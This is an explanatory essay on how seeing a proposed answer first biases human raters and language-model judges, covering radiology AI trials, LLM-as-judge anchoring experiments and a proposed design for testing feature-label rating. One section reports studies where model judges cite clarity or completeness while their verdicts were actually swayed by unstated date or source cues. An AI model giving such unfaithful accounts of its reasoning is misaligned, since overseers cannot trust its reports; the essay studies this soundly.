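Seeing the AI's answer first had the most influence when the X-ray was hard to interpret. Among findings that radiologists often disagree about, those who saw the AI first reported 73% of the ones it flagged, while the other radiologists reported 64%. The two groups were virtually the same on the remaining findings. They also differed little on findings that needed urgent care (67% and 65%), perhaps because everyone checked those carefully. These comparisons are more tentative because Fogliato and colleagues made them after seeing the main results, but the annotation studies also showed larger effects on ambiguous material.

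Seeing the AI's answer first made radiologists more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Radiologists who saw it first also agreed more with one another (a kappa of 0.55, against 0.49), as the earlier model of a shared pull on two raters predicts.

Seeing the AI's answer first had a mixed effect on radiologists' confidence. Both groups gave similar probabilities for the findings they reported. But when radiologists reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its answer first wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for the other group. When the AI had flagged the same finding, they wanted a colleague's opinion less often than the other group did (1% compared with 3%).

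Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, although one had an extra step. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), the psychologist Michael Bernstein assumes that reading an image twice will take longer. He may still be right, because individual radiologists' averages ranged from about one minute to more than six, and a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a group this small.

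Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments with lay people, which gave inconsistent results. Green and Chen found that answering before seeing the AI's answer made people marginally more accurate, and Buçinca and colleagues found that it made them less likely to follow wrong advice. Another study by Fogliato found no difference.

### Holding on to the first answer

The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, and only about 5% of the answers the AI disagreed with. The AI alone was 94% accurate, better than either group, so the radiologists who diagnosed first probably changed too few. The gap between the groups may therefore mean that those who saw the AI's answer first trusted it too much, that those who diagnosed first trusted it too little, or both.

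Changing an answer also took effort, because it meant going back over a 33-finding form they had just completed. A feature rater who sees the evidence before the label has no earlier score to defend, but may still defend their written interpretation, as the people watching blurred pictures seemed to defend their early guesses.

People who commit first don't always ignore the machine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI's estimate and gave a final one. The weight of advice measures how far they moved:

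weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its answer. The average weight was 0.51, so someone who started at 40% and saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically end up near 50%. Experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* treats this movement as anchoring, but averaging two equally good estimates is also a sensible way to reduce error, and the weight alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. The experts may have moved more than the veterinary radiologists because a percentage, like a five-point rating, can be moved partway toward the AI's answer, while a yes-or-no answer can only be kept or reversed.

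*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and Chen, tested 70 clinicians and found little difference in accuracy between having an AI give its opinion before the clinician and having it do so after. In both cases, the AI then combined the two opinions in a summary. Clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used only their usual resources.

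The comparison is hard to interpret because the order also changed the AI's answers. According to The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the AI often repeated the clinician's ideas when it went second. In a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. Clinicians who went first may have received less useful advice as a result. Feature rating avoids this problem if the label is written before the rater starts and is the same in both conditions.

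### A good or bad start with the system

Raters usually judge many labels in a session, so the quality of the first few might affect how they treat the rest. Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (2021), using a tool for searching cooking videos. The 110 students in the analysis used it to check whether kitchen staff had followed a set of rules, such as using pineapples on no more than three days a week. The tool's AI recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others poorly, such as pineapples. All the students worked through the same rules, but some began with rules that showed the AI's strengths and others with rules that showed its weaknesses.

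Students who saw the AI's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first. But the weaknesses-first group underestimated how well the AI recognised the things it was good at, and were less sure of their estimates. Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression led people to rely on the AI too much, while a bad one left them with a less accurate picture of what it could do.

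Tiredness could also explain part of the result. The students who started with the strengths reached the difficult rules last, when they may have been less willing to open the videos and check. The order of the rules had a modest effect, accounting for about 6% of the variation in errors.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, found a much weaker effect in two larger experiments with 713 people in total. A fictitious AI drew a box to mark the face in each blurred photograph, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%. The order had a small effect on how closely people followed the AI and none on how accurate or trustworthy they thought it was. In the second experiment, where people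 believed the AI had been updated between two sessions, the order had no effect on how closely they followed it.

The difference between the two studies may come from how much evidence people had to look at. The students chose which videos to watch, so those who trusted the tool could skip checking. In the face experiments, the photograph was always in front of the participant. A rater with a fixed page of extracts is closer to the face experiments, but can still skim if there are 20 long extracts. Beck and colleagues' participants, who had the company tables in front of them, also did about equally well after a good or bad start.

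### Explanations that make any answer more convincing

Some interfaces also explain the proposed label, for example by highlighting the words in each extract that supposedly support it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested how such explanations affect people's judgement, using three datasets and an AI about as accurate as the participants. Seeing the AI's answers improved people's performance, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

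Explanations had a similar effect in the cooking study. After the main task, Nourani and colleagues asked the students to predict whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search. Students who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions than students who hadn't, but both groups got about 60% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

A large meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, quoted in Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, found that explanations had no significant average effect on how well people and AI performed together. Explanations could still change people's judgements, because if they raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally, the gains and losses will partly cancel.

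A spot check of feature labels can misestimate the share that are right even when raters' verdicts become more accurate. Suppose that 70% of a model's labels are right, and that raters accept 85% of the right ones and 35% of the wrong ones. They accept 70% of the labels overall, which matches the true share, and 79% of their verdicts are correct. Now suppose that highlighted words raise both acceptance rates by 10 points. The raters' verdicts are now correct 83% of the time, but they accept 80% of the labels, so the researchers' estimate is 10 points too high. Showing the label first could have the same effect if it makes raters more likely to accept both right and wrong labels.

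### Is following the machine a bias?

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested whether people follow an AI because they lack time to adjust away from its answer. They gave 47 online workers facts about a student and an AI's prediction of whether the student would pass a class, then asked for the workers' own prediction. For eight of the 36 students, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. The workers rejected 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds per student and 67% when they had 25 seconds. The trend only just reached statistical significance.

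A second experiment, with 479 people, gave weaker evidence that more time helps. On cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time. People who saw its prediction were right 36.4% of the time when they had 18 seconds for every case, and 37.5% when they had 25 seconds for the low-confidence cases. The figure rose to 43.8% when the researchers also told people that the AI's confidence was low. Across all cases, every group was right 61% or 62% of the time.

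Rastogi and colleagues attribute the losses to anchoring. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, replies that the participants may just have believed what the researchers told them. The instructions said that the AI was 85% accurate, and the researchers had chosen practice cases that supported that figure. The AI's real accuracy in the second experiment was about 60%.

The model that Rastogi and colleagues use to define anchoring shows why this matters. If passing and failing are equally likely to begin with, it reduces to:

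odds of passing = (evidence from the student's record)^α × (evidence from the AI's prediction)^β

An unbiased person has α = β = 1, and someone who anchors on the AI has a β above 1. A prediction from an AI that is right 85% of the time favours its answer by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 to 1. An unbiased person who believes the 85% figure should follow the AI unless the student's record favours the other answer by more than that. At 60% accuracy, the prediction favours its answer by only 1.5 to 1, and a person who knew this would need a β of about 4.3 to behave the same way. Rastogi and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI, which isn't enough to tell whether someone was biased or simply believed the AI was accurate.

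The effect of time could also reflect reasonable deference to the AI, since somebody with 10 seconds has had little chance to find evidence of their own. Collins adds that when the AI was right, people who saw its predictions did better than people working alone. He thinks people more often rely on AI too little than too much. He cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

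Collins's objection is a good one against experiments that compare seeing an AI's answer with not seeing it. It has less force against the X-ray experiment, where both groups had the same AI output and the same description of the tool before they gave their final answers. If the radiologists had only been giving the AI's answer the weight it deserved, the timing of that answer shouldn't have mattered. The red triangle is also hard to explain as useful information, since the score was already on the screen. But the difference between the groups shows only that at least one of them weighed the AI's answer wrongly. Collins could fairly say it was the group who diagnosed first, since they disregarded a tool more accurate than they were.

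Even reasonable deference to the labelling model is a problem in a spot check of labels. The researchers want to know what the extracts show, but a deferring rater's answer also reflects the model's reputation.

### Learning to trust the tool, or no longer checking it

Trust in a tool also changes over months and years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The records cover 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists, including scans from before the tool arrived. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second.

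The radiologists may have learned from later results that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun checking its reports less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the data fit either explanation, and they mention a third, that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. Radiologists diagnosed a clot on about 10% of all scans both before and after the tool arrived, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

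Measuring how often radiologists looked at the AI's evidence doesn't help much either. Those who opened its image preview for about 8% of alerts accepted 81% of the clots it reported, and so did those who opened it for about 45%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was ignoring the tool and the second was examining its claims closely. Radiologists in between, who opened the preview for about 26% of alerts, accepted the most (91%).

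Researchers can also ask people why they changed their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and could then revise their own. When they changed their category, they were about as likely to say the AI had pointed out something they had missed as to say they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. The category changes suggest the trainees looked at the image again, while the confidence changes may not have involved the image at all. People don't always know why they changed their minds, so these answers are only a rough guide.

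Including answers known to be wrong is a more reliable way to separate learning from over-reliance. Someone who has learned when to trust the tool should accept more of its right answers without accepting more of its wrong ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The AI was right about the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong about 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

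Another experiment with false answers is closer to feature rating because it used ratings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) on each of 20 brain scans, once with the AI's marks and once without. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the mark and 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%.

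Each experience level contributed only 30 readings of these scans, so the difference between levels is uncertain. It is also unclear who would count as experienced at rating features. Radiologists learn from later scans and operations whether they were right, but someone who has rated a thousand feature labels may never have learned which labels were wrong.

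## Are language models that rate labels swayed too?

Language models write and score most feature labels, and a model, like a person, can read the label before or after the texts. No published study seems to have tested whether this order changes a model's scores. Paulo and colleagues had models score labels of real features, as did Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *C²R*, but neither group varied when the model read the label. Experiments on bias in language-model judges have tested other influences, such as earlier scores or notes about who wrote a text.

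### Predicting activations from a label

Some automated scores test a label by using it to make predictions. One model reads texts that activate a feature and writes the label. A second model, the scorer, reads the label and predicts which of several new texts activate the feature.

Paulo and colleagues use two main versions of this test. In *detection*, the scorer gets the label and five texts in random order, and answers 1 for each text where it expects the feature to be active and 0 for the others. *Fuzzing* has the same format, but some words in each text are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the label. Each feature has 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating ones, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.5.

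The two scores can differ a lot. A label describing verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. When the prompt marked the words "is needed", the scorer could match them to the label. But the label was too vague about context for the scorer to identify which whole passages would activate the feature.

In both tasks, the prompt gives the label before the texts. However, the scorer doesn't know which texts activate the feature, so false alarms should offset any extra hits caused by the label, as they would for a human rater in the same position. The prompt also encourages some loose matching. In one worked example, the label specifies the tight end position in American football, but the sample answer accepts a passage about tackles and guards.

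Paulo and colleagues also scored random labels, which work as decoys. The random labels had a median score of 0.51 on both tasks, compared with 0.76 (fuzzing) and 0.74 (detection) for real labels. The online raters in the CLIP-Dissect study rated decoys much more favorably, but this doesn't show that language models are harder to sway than people, because even a very suggestible scorer would get about half the answers right with a random label. Random non-activating texts also seldom reveal that a label is slightly too broad, whether the judge is a person or a model.

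### When the judge knows the feature was active

In rubric scoring, the judge reads a label together with a text that activates the feature and rates how well the two match. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus as the judge. The judge knows the feature was active, so it can look for a reason why the label might fit. Shown the label "missing" and a passage about a cancelled train, a model could easily write that the passage concerns an absent service. In detection, the same loose reading would lower its score whenever the passage did not activate the feature.

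Paulo and colleagues asked people to do a similar task, rating labels against individual texts on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to a full description of the activation. Across 81 labels and 700 texts, the rank correlation of these ratings was 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores, so rubric and prediction scores broadly agree on which labels are better. But neither rank correlation nor agreement between raters can detect uniformly inflated ratings, and with correlations this far below 1, people may also have overrated some individual labels.

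### An earlier score in the prompt

The largest experiment on anchoring in model judges tested the effect of seeing an earlier score rather than a label. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. In the first condition, the model saw only the task, the text and the grading rubric. In the second, the prompt added that the text was a revision. In the third, the prompt also gave an attempt number and a score presented as coming from an earlier review, but actually chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. The researchers ran each combination 100 times at each of four settings of the model's randomness, making 192,000 attempted evaluations.

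Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the prompt included an earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by an average of 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell by only 0.03. The share of texts that passed dropped by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Grades for code reviews hardly changed (0.05 points), but grades for the other kinds of text fell by about 0.3. All the earlier scores were low, so the experiment didn't test whether a high score would raise grades. The models are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

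The models may not have been adjusting from the number. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 with no extra information, 4.80 when the prompt described it as a revision and 4.36 when the prompt added an earlier score. An earlier score of 1 had much the same effect as one of 3.9, so the model may have treated any earlier score as a sign that the text had failed. For one summary, though, the model's grade rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, which looks more like ordinary anchoring. Collins's objection to the human experiments also applies here, since the prompt presented the scores as genuine.

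Research on the inner workings of models doesn't settle the question for labels. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) put an irrelevant slot-machine number before multiple-choice estimation questions and traced its influence through four Qwen and Llama models. Low and high numbers acted through much the same pathways within a model, mostly in the middle to late layers of Qwen and in earlier layers of Llama. The number was always one of the answer options, but a label like "missing" is not a point on a rating scale, so it may well act through different pathways.

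A second experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues was closer to the task of rating feature labels. GPT-4.1 classified 441 business messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and people had already supplied the correct answers. For 219 of the messages, the researchers compared GPT-4.1's answers with and without a wrong category in the prompt, presented as an earlier verdict. The wrong category lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages GPT-4.1 had classified correctly without the suggestion, it switched 17 (10.2%) to the suggested wrong category.

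An older classifier had misclassified the other 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it couldn't see the classifier's verdict and 11.3% when it could, so seeing the verdict prevented nearly half of the corrections. Words as well as numbers can therefore sway a model judge. But the model had to choose a category from a fixed list, not rate how well a category fit.

Asking the judge to reason step by step did not stop earlier scores from influencing it. On one summary, seeing an earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's grade by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt and by 0.63 when the prompt asked for an analysis of each criterion first. With a warning to ignore earlier scores, the drop was 0.46. The warning worked better on the 219 business messages, where accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the wrong category. It helped less on the messages the older classifier had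 got wrong, where seeing the error still reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5%.

An automated labelling system could easily recreate these conditions. When an agent revises a label over several rounds, as in the study by Liu and colleagues, the judge might see the scores from earlier rounds. Removing those scores from the prompt is simpler than asking the judge to ignore them. Other scores in the prompt may matter too. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the score attached to a reference answer among the details that can shift a model's ratings.

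### Reasons that leave out the cue

Language-model judges usually explain their scores, but the explanations may not reveal what influenced the scores. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two answers to a question. The prompt described one answer as written in 2025 and the other in 1950. Across 100 pairs, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and 42% when it was dated 1950. For Gemini, the figures were 58% and 42%. Both models gave reasons like clarity and completeness, and never mentioned the dates.

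These cues were about a text's source. If they have the same effect on ratings of feature labels, a judge told that a strong model wrote the label might rate it higher and then cite matching words to justify the rating. Reading the justification wouldn't reveal this bias, because the matching words could really be there.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tried to prevent this kind of rationalisation. They had five small open models compare pairs of summaries, both written by the same language model. The summaries were so alike that when two people checked 100 pairs, one person called 94 ties and the other 92. In some conditions the prompt attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older method. The table shows the range across the five judges.

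| What the judge did | Ties, no source given | Ties, source given | Chose summary 1, no source given | Chose summary 1, source given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a verdict directly | 0% | 0% | 46–55% | 75–100% |
| Considered set criteria, then gave a verdict | 71–84% | 8–22% | 10–21% | 66–92% |
| Quoted evidence, then scored, then gave a verdict | 82–94% | 83–93% | 3–9% | 4–9% |

The last row shows their remedy, Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations to support them. It can't change the notes afterwards, and it must base its scores and verdict on them alone. Considering the criteria without this restriction gave little protection, much like the step-by-step reasoning in the GPT-4.1 experiment.

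The results are harder to interpret than the table suggests. When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the sources, judges that gave a direct verdict still chose summary 1 at least 75% of the time, although a judge following the source information should have switched to summary 2. The paper describes this as following the cue in one place and as moving against it in another. The attributions clearly changed the verdicts, but it is uncertain whether the judges were responding to the attributions' meaning. The test of the remedy was also easy to pass, because a judge that called every pair a tie would have looked perfectly resistant. Pairs with a clear winner would show whether a judge using the remedy can resist the cue and still recognise quality.

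Proof-Before-Preference shows the judge the sources while it is writing its notes, so it is also not evidence-first in the sense used for feature rating. The equivalent for features would be a judge that reads the label, quotes the words in each text that support or contradict it, and then scores. The label could still influence which words the judge quotes, just as a suggested diagnosis influenced which signs LeBlanc's students reported. Withholding the label until the notes were complete would guard against this, but Tapwal and colleagues did not test that version.

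### What agreement with people can show

Researchers often justify using a model as a scorer by showing that it agrees with people. Jin and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score their labels while testing a new way to train SAEs. One model wrote a label from 15 activating examples, and GPT-5-mini used the label to predict which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. Three people then did the same prediction task for 30 features, making 450 predictions each. On average, their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time.

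That agreement is far higher than chance would produce. If the person and the model each marked a third of the texts at random, they would agree about 56% of the time, and correcting for this gives a kappa of about 0.94. But many of the predictions were easy. In a sample prompt for a feature about round shapes, nine of the 15 texts contain neither "round" nor "circular" and are about topics such as Facebook or refunds. The only hard case is "the eleventh round" of a racing series, which uses the word "round" but doesn't refer to a shape.

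Agreement on each feature's score was weaker, with correlations averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people. Most predictions were correct, so a feature's score depended on one or two difficult texts, and a single disagreement could change its ranking.

The 97.3% figure also implies that people and the model made many of the same mistakes. GPT-5-mini's accuracy in the main evaluation was about 92%, so if the 30 features were typical, it would have been wrong on about 35 of the 450 predictions. A person who disagreed with it on only 12 predictions must have shared at least 23 of those errors. Reading the same label can't explain this, because the annotators never saw the model's labels and wrote their own from the same activating examples. The most likely explanation is that those examples, which came from the feature's strongest activations, misled both the people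 and the model about when else it would be active.

The comparison therefore supports using GPT-5-mini in place of people for this prediction task. It does not test whether seeing a label first biases people or GPT-5-mini, because the people never read a supplied label and GPT-5-mini always did.

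## How could an experiment measure the bias?

An experiment could compare people who read the label first, people who read the evidence first and people who never see the label. Researchers would need a question that all three groups can answer, which rules out asking how well the label fits, because the third group hasn't seen it. The questions that all three groups could answer measure different things from one another.

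### A question every rater can answer

The simplest solution is to have label-free raters study the examples, write down an interpretation, and then see the label and rate it. Everyone then rates the same label on the same scale, so the difference between the groups is the order effect. But this turns the label-free group into an evidence-first group, which leaves two groups instead of three.

Raters can also predict activations on held-out examples, with or without a label. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested this without labels on 21 participants, using two features of an SAE for images, one active on bare branches and one on bodies of water. Participants named each concept from five images, then estimated how strongly the feature would respond to different parts of ten more images. They spent an average of 25 minutes on the two features together. Predictions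 can show whether a label helped or harmed a rater's understanding, but not whether the rater approved of the label, because someone who recognizes that a decoy label is wrong can ignore it and still predict well.

A general interpretability score, such as "how clear is the pattern?", is quicker to collect, and all three groups can give one. But it rates the feature rather than the label, and a rater may see a clear pattern that has nothing to do with the label. There is also no correct score to compare it with, so researchers can't tell whether a higher score from label-first raters is a mistake.

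The last option is blind matching. Raters write their own labels, and judges who don't know the raters' groups decide whether each label means the same as the proposed one. If the judges had to pick the proposed label out of a list of five, guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Matching measures how often people reach the proposed label unaided, but it can't include label-first raters because they could copy what they had read.

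A rating after a late reveal is therefore the best main outcome, with prediction on held-out examples as a second measure. People are poor judges of what influences them, so asking raters whether the label affected their ratings would be less reliable, though much easier. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) describes a study in which shoppers compared four pairs of socks. They tended to prefer whichever pair was furthest to the right, but denied that its position had mattered and attributed their preference to the quality of the socks.

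### Two orders and two kinds of label

The experiment should use a two-by-two design that varies when raters see the label and whether the label is correct. Some raters see the label before the evidence and others see it after, and all of them judge a mix of correct labels and incorrect decoys. Varying only the order could show that the two groups' ratings differ, but not which group is more accurate.

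Apart from when they first see the label, the groups should differ as little as possible. Both should see the same examples and have the label and examples in view when they give the rating. Both should also write down what the examples have in common, the label-first group after reading the label, because otherwise one group would put in more effort. The researchers should tell both groups the same thing about the labels, for instance that half are wrong. That deals with Collins's objection that people may follow an AI only because the researchers told them it was accurate.

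A rater can't judge the same feature in both orders, because once they have read the label, they can't go back to interpreting the examples without it. They also can't judge it with both labels, because seeing the correct one would give away the decoy. The comparison therefore has to be between different people judging the same feature. It is safer to keep each person in one order throughout, since people who have practised interpreting the examples for themselves may carry on doing so when the label comes first. With 20 features, half the raters in each order group could get correct labels for features 1 to 10 and decoys for the rest, while the other half get the reverse. Every feature then appears in all four combinations of order and label, so an unusually easy feature can't favour one of them.

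Language models are easier to test for this bias than people are, because a model that keeps no memory between sessions can judge the same feature in both orders. But a hundred runs of one model still count as only one rater, and they give little evidence about other models.

### Which labels are right?

The design depends on knowing which labels are correct, and for most features nobody does. The neurons in the last layer of an image classifier are an exception, because training makes each one respond to a named class, such as "coffee mug". *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) used these neurons to check an automatic test of labels. The test generates images from a label and measures how often they activate the neuron more strongly than control photographs do. Across four networks, true class names scored 0.98 or 0.99 out of 1, and random ones scored 0.44 to 0.49, about chance level.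 But labels for these neurons may be too easy for human raters to judge. If everyone accepts the correct labels and rejects the decoys, seeing the label first can't make any difference to the ratings.

Researchers can also construct their own features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data with known features, including correlated and nested ones, to test whether SAEs recover them. The data are lists of numbers, so a rater would have nothing to read. To make a readable version, a researcher might start from a rule, such as "the writer has left something out", collect passages that fit it, mark the relevant words and present them as activating examples. The researcher would know the correct label, but the examples would be tidier than those of most real features.

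For real SAE features, a high automated score isn't enough to establish that a label is right, so the experiment needs a separate test. Huang and colleagues checked 300 GPT-2 labels and found a correlation of −0.1 between OpenAI's score and their own F1-score. All 300 had high OpenAI scores, which would weaken any correlation, but a researcher would be tempted to treat labels with such scores as correct.

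Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known meanings to test how consistently different measures ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation between the label and the activations scored highest, averaging 0.88 out of 1, while recall averaged 0.67.

To calculate a correlation, somebody must judge whether the label applies to many inputs, including ones that don't activate the feature, and small error rates can greatly distort the result. In their crowdsourcing study, Oikarinen and colleagues found that paid raters were wrong about 13% of the time when judging whether an image contained a concept. If a concept appears in 10 of 1,000 images, a rater with that error rate will spot it in about nine of them and also report it in about 129 others. Choosing the most informative images and combining several people's answers with Bayes' rule cut the estimated cost of the study from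 $108,000 to $720 for the same accuracy.

### Choosing the decoys

The easiest decoy to make is a label taken from another feature. Huang and colleagues paired labels with random neurons and got an average F1-score of zero, so these decoys are reliably wrong. But they are also easy to reject, so a study that used only them could miss bias that appears when a label is nearly right.

A near-miss decoy shares something with the examples but gets the pattern wrong. For feature 10361, which is active on phrases such as "citation omitted", the decoy "legal citations" would name the right setting but leave out the omission. An over-broad decoy covers the pattern and much else. Kim and colleagues describe one feature, 13256, that is active only on "state", and another, 13143, that is active on other words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford". The label "words beginning with 'sta'"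 would be an over-broad decoy for feature 13256, because it would match every activating example but also include words that don't activate the feature.

Both groups therefore need some well-chosen inactive examples, such as a text containing "station", or nearly everyone will accept the over-broad label whether they see the label or the examples first. Researchers should report results for random, near-miss and over-broad decoys separately, because a single average could hide a large effect on one kind. The decoys should match the correct labels in length and style, or raters may learn to reject them by their wording.

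Hidden test items have worked in a simpler task. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, annotators compared new texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where the new texts came from. They rated 96% of the 24 texts that activated the feature as closely related or indistinguishable, and all 16 texts written for other features as weakly related or unrelated. The annotators were clearly paying attention, but the two groups of texts differed much more than a correct label differs from a near miss.

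### Separating judgement from willingness to accept

Suppose the experiment produced the following invented results, counting a rating of 4 or 5 as acceptance.

| | Correct labels accepted | Decoys accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-first | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Label-first | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Label-first raters accept more correct labels and more decoys. They might be worse at telling the two apart, or they might just say yes more readily. Signal detection theory can separate these explanations. It assumes that each label gives the rater an impression of how well it fits, and that the rater accepts any label whose impression passes a threshold. Correct labels give stronger impressions on average, but their range overlaps with that of decoys.

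Let H be the share of correct labels accepted and F the share of decoys accepted. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct labels and decoys. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 when the threshold is halfway between the two averages and negative when the rater leans towards accepting labels.

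For the evidence-first group, d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and c = 0. For the label-first group, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25, so d′ = 1.53 and c = −0.51. Sensitivity is therefore only 0.15 lower in the label-first group, while the criterion is 0.51 lower. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.68, a group that accepted 90% of the correct labels would have accepted 34% of the decoys rather than 40%. So about 14 of the 20 extra percentage points of decoy acceptance come from greater willingness to accept, and about six from poorer discrimination.

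"Willingness" describes what the raters did but doesn't explain it. Raters who see the label first might lower their standards, or they might actually see more matches for every label, good or bad. If all their impressions rose by the same amount, c would fall just as it does when the threshold drops. Asking raters to mark the supporting extracts, as in the test proposed for anchoring, would help distinguish these two explanations.

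An individual rater who accepts all ten correct labels has H = 1, which is a problem because z(1) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same theory to people checking AI work, describes the usual correction of adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. The rater's H then becomes 10.5/11, or about 0.95.

A real experiment found a similar pattern in a different task. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, a task similar to deciding whether a label fits a set of extracts. Some saw recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. The three groups with recommendations had criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people who had no help. Sensitivity and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. A group that could explore the evidence with AI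 tools but saw no recommendation had nearly the same criterion as the people without help. Knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but didn't affect the criterion.

That experiment compared seeing a recommendation with not seeing one, so it did not test the effect of order. Each person also judged only ten sets in training and ten in the test, so the experiment could have failed to detect a modest change in sensitivity.

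Language models can also shift their criterion without a reliable change in sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether texts were written by AI, and varied the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. The criterion shifted reliably in all 14 comparisons where models didn't give nearly the same answer to everything, while sensitivity shifted reliably in only three. So researchers who tell a model judge how many labels are wrong should give the same figure in both orders.

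### When is it rational to lean towards yes?

A low criterion isn't always a mistake. If most labels are right, a rater who is unsure should usually accept. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, give the formula for the best criterion, which for labels becomes:

best c = ln(β) / d′

β = (share of wrong labels / share of right labels) × (cost of accepting a wrong label / cost of rejecting a right one)

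If 70% of labels are right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β is 3/7. With a d′ of 1.53, the best criterion is −0.55, and the label-first raters are close to it, at −0.51. They would be right about 81% of these labels, compared with 80% for the evidence-first raters. In the experiment, where half the labels are decoys, the best criterion is 0, and the label-first raters would be right only 75% of the time. A readiness to accept labels can therefore help people on a site where most labels are good, yet show up as a bias in the experiment. This is another reason to tell raters how many of the labels are wrong.

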